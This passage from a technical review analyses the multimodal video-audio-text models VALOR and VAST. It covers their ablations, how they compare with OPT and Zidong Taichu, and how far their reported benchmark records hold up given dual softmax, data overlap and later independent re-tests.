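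VAST also uses modality grouping, which Chen and colleagues credit to VALOR. Vision, audio and subtitles can form seven combinations, and VAST trains on all but two of them, subtitles alone and subtitles with audio. Each of the five remaining groups has its own contrastive, matching and captioning loss, for a total of fifteen. Only VAST-27M has the data for all five groups. VALOR-1M supports the three without subtitles, and the image collections support only vision and text.

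The next table gives R@1 after pretraining on VAST-27M with different inputs and then fine-tuning. These tests used a smaller vision encoder than the final model's and kept it frozen during training. Fine-tuning used all three inputs in the last row and the same inputs as pretraining in the other rows.

| Pretraining inputs | MSRVTT | YouCook2 | VALOR-32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 47.5 | 14.0 | 56.5 |
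| Vision and audio | 53.8 | 30.3 | 62.6 |
| Vision and subtitles | 49.5 | 42.6 | 48.2 |
| All three | 53.0 | 44.0 | 58.8 |
| All three, with grouping | 55.3 | 45.9 | 62.2 |

On MSRVTT, using all three inputs instead of vision alone adds 5.5 points, and grouping adds another 2.3. Part of the 5.5-point gain comes from the captions, because the vision-only model apparently trained on merged captions, which suit a frames-only model less well than vision captions do.

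Without grouping, adding subtitles to vision and audio lowered R@1 on both MSRVTT and VALOR-32K. With vision and subtitles, the model did worse on VALOR-32K than with vision alone. Chen and colleagues attribute the VALOR-32K result to the model having learned to rely on subtitles, which are scarce in that dataset. Grouping recovered nearly all of the loss, and this is the best evidence for grouping in the VAST paper. However, the test used only three groups (vision with audio, vision with subtitles, and all three inputs), so it doesn't show whether five are better.

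### Comparison with OPT

| | OPT (2021) | VALOR and VAST (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encoders for each kind of input | Yes | Yes, though VAST uses one for captions and subtitles |
| Training for both understanding and generation | Yes | Yes |
| Visual input | Still images | Video and still images |
| Audio input | Spoken descriptions | The clip's own soundtrack |
| Preparation for missing inputs | Hides modalities at random | Trains on chosen groups |
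| How modalities combine | One joint encoder | Cross-attention from text |
| Output | Text and images | Text |

VALOR groups modalities instead of hiding them, so unlike OPT, it doesn't need complete triplets. It can also train on collections without sound, such as WebVid-2.5M, by using only the text–vision group for them.

There is also some evidence for cross-attention. Liu and colleagues tested five designs for the captioning task. The one that seems closest to the joint encoder in *OPT* puts text, vision and audio through the same attention layers. It scored lowest on both benchmarks, with 56.0 CIDEr on MSRVTT and 48.2 on VALOR-32K, against 59.0 and 50.0 for the design they chose. Cross-attention also lets the text encoder work alone, which a fast search requires.

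Liu and colleagues may have meant the loss of image generation to be temporary, since they planned to add image and sound generation to VALOR. But VAST still produces only text.

OPT likely had some influence on VALOR, since the two models share authors, but this is an inference, as neither Liu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues cite OPT. The features that all three models share were also common elsewhere by 2023, so they don't establish that VALOR is a revised OPT. CoCa, a Google model from 2022, already combined contrastive learning with caption writing, and Chen and colleagues describe their training tasks as building on conventional ones.

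### Comparison with Zidong Taichu

According to MindSpore, Taichu 1.0 brings images, text and speech into a common representation and can generate each from the others. The common representation is similar in aim to VALOR's alignment task. Taichu 1.0's range of outputs is closer to OPT's than to VALOR's or VAST's.

The grouped alignment that Zhu describes in Taichu 2.0 resembles VALOR's but would have been harder to apply. Taichu 2.0 handles five kinds of data besides text, which can form 31 combinations to align with text, compared with three combinations in VALOR. In VALOR, even three extra groups lowered most of the main scores, so the Taichu team probably had to choose its groups carefully. There is no known public list of the groups it used.

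The two lines of work also used different hardware and software. The group trained VALOR and VAST on Nvidia processors with PyTorch, the most widely used framework for AI research. Taichu uses Huawei's Ascend processors and MindSpore framework, with computing power from the Wuhan AI Computing Center. According to MindSpore, part of the purpose was to develop a complete Chinese system of hardware and software. VALOR's code would not run on that system without changes, but developers can convert models between frameworks. OPT also ran on Nvidia processors despite its similarity to Taichu 1.0, so the difference is only weak evidence against a shared design.

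A bigger difference is that the newest Taichu models, such as ZDTaichu5.0-9B, include a large language model, while VALOR and VAST do not. *From Multi-Modal Pre-Training to Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two generations of multimodal models. The first followed BERT in learning general features but had to be fine-tuned for each task, which limited its versatility. The second is built around a large language model and can handle many tasks without such fine-tuning. VALOR and VAST belong mostly to the first generation, although both can do some tasks zero-shot. Chen and colleagues wrote that VAST would need a large language model to become more general.

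## What the reported results show and how to read them

VALOR and VAST led many benchmarks in 2023. The table compares them with the best other model that Chen and colleagues list for each test. The scores are now dated, but later teams still use them as reference points.

| Task and measure | Benchmark | Best other model | VALOR | VAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video retrieval (R@1) | MSRVTT | 58.8 | 54.4 | 63.9 |
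| | DiDeMo | 70.4 | 57.6 | 72.0 |
| | ActivityNet | 66.8 | 63.4 | 70.5 |
| | VATEX | 71.1 | 76.9 | 83.0 |
| | VALOR-32K | 43.4 | 73.2 | 80.0 |
| Video captioning (CIDEr) | MSRVTT | 75.9 | 74.0 | 78.0 |
| | VATEX | 94.5 | 95.8 | 99.5 |
| Question answering (accuracy) | MSRVTT-QA | 49.5 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| | ActivityNet-QA | 47.9 | 48.6 | 50.4 |
| Sound retrieval (R@1) | AudioCaps | 42.5 | 40.1 | 52.0 |
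| Sound captioning (CIDEr) | AudioCaps | 78.7 | 74.1 | 78.2 |

The VALOR scores are for the larger model, except in the two AudioCaps rows. In DiDeMo and ActivityNet, the videos are longer and each query is a whole paragraph. The VATEX captioning scores aren't comparable with the MSRVTT ones because they were measured after an extra round of reinforcement learning, which usually rewards a model directly for its CIDEr score.

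Chen and colleagues claim 22 new records for VAST, and the count is right. Their main comparison has 27 tests, of which VAST won 22, tied one and lost four. It won all 14 tests on videos with sound or subtitles. Three of the four losses were on still images, where VAST has no sound or subtitles to use:

- On VQAv2, a set of questions about images, it scored 80.2 against 84.3 for Google's PaLI.
- In captioning images from COCO, it scored 149.0 against 154.9 for OFA, and also fell below VALOR's 152.5.
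- In COCO retrieval, it scored 68.0 against 68.3 for BLIP-2.

The fourth loss was AudioCaps captioning, by half a point.

The winning margins range from 0.4 to 16.7 points, and the small ones are weak evidence that one model is better. VAST's 1.6-point lead on DiDeMo amounts to 16 of 1,003 queries. With that many queries, the standard error of a score around 72 is about 1.4 points, so a different sample of videos could have produced a different winner. VAST's 5.1-point lead on MSRVTT is more convincing.

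### Checking the headline figures

Liu and colleagues report that VALOR beat the previous best R@1 on MSRVTT by 3.8%. This is a relative gain; the score rose 2.2 points, from 57.7 to 59.9. All their headline gains are relative, which makes improvements on low scores look large. The biggest, 38.9% on the first version of the Clotho sound benchmark, is a rise from 12.6 to 17.5.

The 59.9 also depends on a step called *dual softmax*, which adjusts the rankings after the model has scored every query against every clip. In an invented example, clip A has a similarity of 0.8 to query 1 and 0.9 to query 2, while clip B has 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer to query 1 is B, but an ordinary search returns A for both queries. Dual softmax converts each clip's similarities into shares that add up to 1 across the queries. At a temperature of 0.1, query 1's share is 0.27 for clip A and 0.98 for clip B.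 Multiplying the similarities by these shares gives 0.22 for A and 0.69 for B, so B ranks first for query 1.

Dual softmax works well on a benchmark where each clip belongs to one query, because it lowers a clip's score for a query when the clip fits another query better. A search engine that receives one query at a time doesn't have the other queries to compare. Without dual softmax, VALOR's MSRVTT score is 54.4. On VALOR-32K, VAST scores 80.0 without dual softmax, so the fair comparison is with VALOR's 73.2 without it, rather than the 80.9 VALOR reaches with it.

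VALOR's comparison also omits UMT-L and MaMMUT, two models from preprints posted a few weeks earlier, in March 2023. Chen and colleagues list UMT-L at 58.8 on MSRVTT, 70.4 on DiDeMo and 66.8 on ActivityNet without dual softmax, all higher than VALOR's scores without that step. MaMMUT was slightly ahead of VALOR on two question-answering benchmarks. Liu and colleagues may have finished their comparison before these preprints appeared, but other models had probably already beaten several of VALOR's record scores by the time it came out.

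Liu and colleagues also write that VALOR beat Microsoft's GIT2 at captioning VATEX videos with 0.26% as much training data. They compare VALOR's 33.5 million examples with GIT2's 12.9 billion, but leave out the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP, VALOR's vision encoder. Chen and colleagues include those pairs and count 433.5 million examples for VALOR, which is still a small share of GIT2's total, at about 3.4%, but 13 times the original figure.

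For VAST, Chen and colleagues count the vision encoder's data and also arrive at 3.4%. They say VAST is 22.5% of GIT2's size, although their rounded figures of 1.3 and 5.1 billion parameters give about 25%. They also report that VAST beat GIT2 by 67.6 CIDEr points on YouCook2, the narrated cooking videos, but GIT2 received only the frames, while VAST also had the narration. MELTR, an earlier model that used subtitles and so had information similar to VAST's, scored 190.0, which is 8.8 points below VAST.

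A model can also lead at R@1 but trail at R@10. On AudioCaps, VAST ranks the right recording first for 52.0% of queries, against 42.5% for ONE-PEACE, a model from another team. But VAST places the right recording in its top ten for only 82.9% of queries, against 88.4% for ONE-PEACE and 83.1% for the smaller VALOR. On DiDeMo, VAST leads UMT-L at R@1 but trails it at R@10, by 91.4 to 93.5. On these benchmarks, VAST is a better choice than ONE-PEACE or UMT-L for a system that returns one result, but not for one that shows ten.

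### What the extra inputs contribute

VALOR's largest lead is on VALOR-32K, a benchmark from its own group. Liu and colleagues ran the competing models there themselves, using the published code. The strongest, CLIP4Clip, scored 43.4 from frames alone. A version of the smaller VALOR model scored 43.3 without sound or the VALOR-1M training data, and 67.9 with both. The lead comes from the soundtrack and the matching training captions. There is little sign that the rest of VALOR's design is better than CLIP4Clip's. This is a fair result for a benchmark meant to test hearing, but it is weaker evidence about video search in general. On MSRVTT, the same additions produced a smaller gain, from 36.2 to 43.0.

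Subtitles matter even more on YouCook2. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on it without any of their video pretraining, and its R@1 was 6.2 with frames alone and 31.2 with frames and subtitles. Kitchens look alike, so the cook's words are often the best clue to the right clip.

Other benchmarks hardly test sound. Cicchetti, Grassucci and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Gramian Multimodal Representation Learning and Alignment*, that the soundtracks in DiDeMo and ActivityNet often have little to do with the pictures. Their model, GRAM, scored 54.0 on DiDeMo from frames alone and 54.2 with sound. VAST's record on DiDeMo is therefore weak evidence that it uses sound well.

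### Overlap between training and test data

Many of VAST's training captions came from a vision captioner that the group had fine-tuned on MSRVTT and three other benchmarks. This is the main concern with VAST's scores on those benchmarks, because a score is less informative if the model has already learned from the test material.

VAST's R@1 of 49.3 on MSRVTT is zero-shot in the usual sense, because VAST itself was not trained on MSRVTT. But the captioner that wrote millions of its training captions had learned from MSRVTT's human captions, and could have passed on their vocabulary and style. The test would be harder for a model with no such connection to MSRVTT.

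Chen and colleagues don't specify how they divided the data for the captioner, so it may also have trained on test clips. MSRVTT has 10,000 clips and two common divisions. The retrieval division uses 9,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, while the captioning division uses 6,513 for training, 497 for validation and 2,990 for testing. The retrieval training set must therefore contain at least 1,990 of the captioning test clips. If the captioner trained on the retrieval division, its training data included human captions for most of the clips in VAST's captioning test. Even then, that information would have reached VAST only indirectly, through captions of other videos.

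DiDeMo is a cleaner test than MSRVTT because the captioner did not train on it and its videos come from Flickr, while VAST-27M's come from YouTube. VAST's zero-shot score on DiDeMo was 55.5, which is 6.9 points above the previous best, compared with a gain of 7.3 points on MSRVTT. If both figures are right, the captioner's exposure to MSRVTT made little difference.

The pretraining data may also overlap directly with the benchmarks. ActivityNet and YouCook2 take their videos from YouTube, as VAST-27M does, and the group's rules for choosing clips don't mention removing benchmark videos. VALOR's pretraining included MSCOCO, again without details of the split, so its COCO scores come from a model already trained on data from that collection.

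VALOR-1M may contain AudioCaps test clips, because both datasets draw on AudioSet and Liu and colleagues don't mention removing any AudioCaps clips. An overlap would affect the sound results of both models, since VAST also trained on VALOR-1M. One of Chen and colleagues' experiments is consistent with an overlap. The table gives its R@1 for retrieving recordings after pretraining on different data and then fine-tuning on each benchmark.

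| Pretraining data | AudioCaps | Clotho v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None of these corpora | 41.1 | 17.2 |
| WavCaps | 43.2 | 22.0 |
| VALOR-1M | 47.4 | 21.0 |

VALOR-1M helped much more than WavCaps on AudioCaps, but slightly less on Clotho. This could happen if VALOR-1M contains AudioCaps test clips, or if the two datasets have different clips from the same source, with similar sounds and recording conditions. The experiment therefore doesn't prove leakage. Comparing the YouTube identifiers in VALOR-1M and AudioCaps would show whether they share clips, but no such comparison is known, nor any reply from the authors.

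VALOR-32K should not have this leakage problem, because its clips and VALOR-1M's come from separate parts of AudioSet. Models trained on VALOR-1M still have an advantage because the two datasets share a caption style.

### Independent comparisons

Cicchetti and Grassucci's team, at Sapienza University of Rome, has built two models on VAST. GRAM starts from VAST's trained encoders and trains them further for one pass over 150,000 clips from VAST-27M, about 0.6% of the dataset. It differs from VAST in how it compares a caption with a clip.

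VAST merges its summaries of the frames and the sound before comparing them with the caption, so nothing in this comparison requires the frames and sound to match each other. GRAM keeps the summaries separate and treats them as arrows of length 1 that start from the same point. Three arrows span a slanted box, which gets flatter as they turn towards one another. Its volume is

volume = √(1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc)

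where a, b and c are the cosine similarities between caption and frames, caption and sound, and frames and sound. If all three are 0.9, the volume is 0.17. If all three are 0.1, it is 0.99. Training makes the volume small for matching captions and clips and large for mismatched ones. The measure has a blind spot, though. If the caption and frames have identical features, the box is flat and the volume is zero, however badly the sound fits.

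The team's later model, TRIANGLE (Cicchetti, Grassucci and Comminiello, 2025, *A TRIANGLE Enables Multimodal Alignment Beyond Cosine Similarity*), uses the area of the triangle formed by the arrows' tips. The area is also zero when two of the tips coincide, so TRIANGLE adds the ordinary cosine similarity between the two modalities that matter most for the task.

Ghosh, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam then retested TRIANGLE and VAST in *RE-TRIANGLE* (2026). The table gives zero-shot R@1 for finding a video from text.

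| Benchmark | VAST (original paper) | VAST (Rome) | VAST (Amsterdam) | TRIANGLE (Rome) | TRIANGLE (Amsterdam) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSRVTT | 49.3 | 49.3 | 51.0 | 55.2 | 54.4 |
| DiDeMo | 55.5 | 49.5 | 50.6 | 54.9 | 51.7 |
| ActivityNet | – | 51.4 | 49.8 | 59.7 | 58.5 |
| VATEX | – | 80.0 | 79.2 | 83.9 | 82.0 |
| YouCook2 | – | – | 33.9 | – | 14.0 |

The Amsterdam test supports VAST's original score on MSRVTT, but the Amsterdam and Rome teams both measured VAST's DiDeMo score at five or six points below the one Chen and colleagues reported. The number of frames may explain some of this gap. The Rome team used eight per video, while Chen and colleagues used 32 when testing their fine-tuned model on DiDeMo, and a model that sees only a few frames misses more of a long video than of a short one.

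The lower DiDeMo scores also make it uncertain again whether the captioner influenced the results. At around 50, VAST is only one or two points above the previous best of 48.6 on DiDeMo, while its lead is still at least seven points on MSRVTT, which the captioner had trained on. This difference doesn't prove that the captioner caused the larger lead, since the frame counts may differ, but the similar gains in the VAST paper are no longer good evidence that it didn't.

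TRIANGLE's gains over VAST are fairly reliable on ActivityNet, where the two teams found improvements of 8.3 and 8.7 points. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain them, because when the Rome team gave VAST the same additional training on 150,000 clips, it soon overfitted without improving.

VAST scored much higher than TRIANGLE on YouCook2. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the repetitive kitchen scenes and the language of the instructions, which differ from TRIANGLE's other test material. TRIANGLE has no input for subtitles, so if VAST received subtitles in this test, they would account for some of the gap. Fine-tuning on YouCook2 raised TRIANGLE's score to 33.2, close to VAST's zero-shot result, but lowered its MSRVTT score from 54.4 to 24.4.

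The Amsterdam results also give some idea of how much a matching stage like VAST's improves accuracy. After fine-tuning on YouCook2, TRIANGLE scored 9.2 without the matching task and 33.2 with it. The effect in VAST may be smaller or larger, but the 24-point difference suggests that much of these models' accuracy could come from the slower second comparison.

After fine-tuning, the advantage of the newer methods is less certain. Cicchetti and colleagues report that GRAM scored 64.0 on MSRVTT against 56.6 for VAST, but VAST's originally reported score was 63.9. On DiDeMo and ActivityNet, GRAM scored 67.3 and 69.9, both below VAST's original 72.0 and 70.5. Cicchetti and colleagues tested with eight frames, while Chen and colleagues used 16 on MSRVTT and 32 on the other two. GRAM may well be better under equal conditions, but it did not clearly improve on the best scores already reported.

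Many VATEX videos had disappeared from the internet, so the Rome team tested on 431 clips instead of the original 1,500. Their fine-tuned VAST scored 87.5, above the 83.0 in the original paper, probably because there were fewer wrong clips to choose from.

The Rome team also tested how well VAST combines sound and pictures, using 5,000 clips from VGGSound, a benchmark in which the model has to name the main sound in a clip. Without fine-tuning, VAST was right for 25.6% of clips from sound alone, 38.7% from frames alone and 39.6% from both. Adding sound to the frames gained less than a point, even though the task is to identify sounds. TRIANGLE, which uses the same types of encoder, reached 44.8% with both. VAST's encoders apparently captured useful information about sound that the model didn't fully use when it combined sound with frames.

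### VAST's place since 2024

By late 2024 VAST no longer had the best zero-shot score on MSRVTT. The GRAM paper lists VideoPrism, a Google model that uses only frames, at 51.4, and GRAM at 54.8 with frames, sound and subtitles. VAST remained useful as a starting point, because a team could improve its trained encoders in a short training run on four A100 processors. *FoleyGRAM* (2025) uses GRAM's encoders in a system that creates a soundtrack for a video, a task that Liu and colleagues had hoped to add to VALOR.

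The Rome and Amsterdam comparisons cover retrieval and classification, so they don't test VAST's record results from 2023 in captioning and question answering. They also don't test the effect of adding a large language model, which Chen and colleagues thought would make VAST more general. CASIA's ZDTaichu5.0-9B includes a large language model, but its listed inputs don't include audio, so it isn't a direct replacement for VAST on a benchmark such as VALOR-32K.
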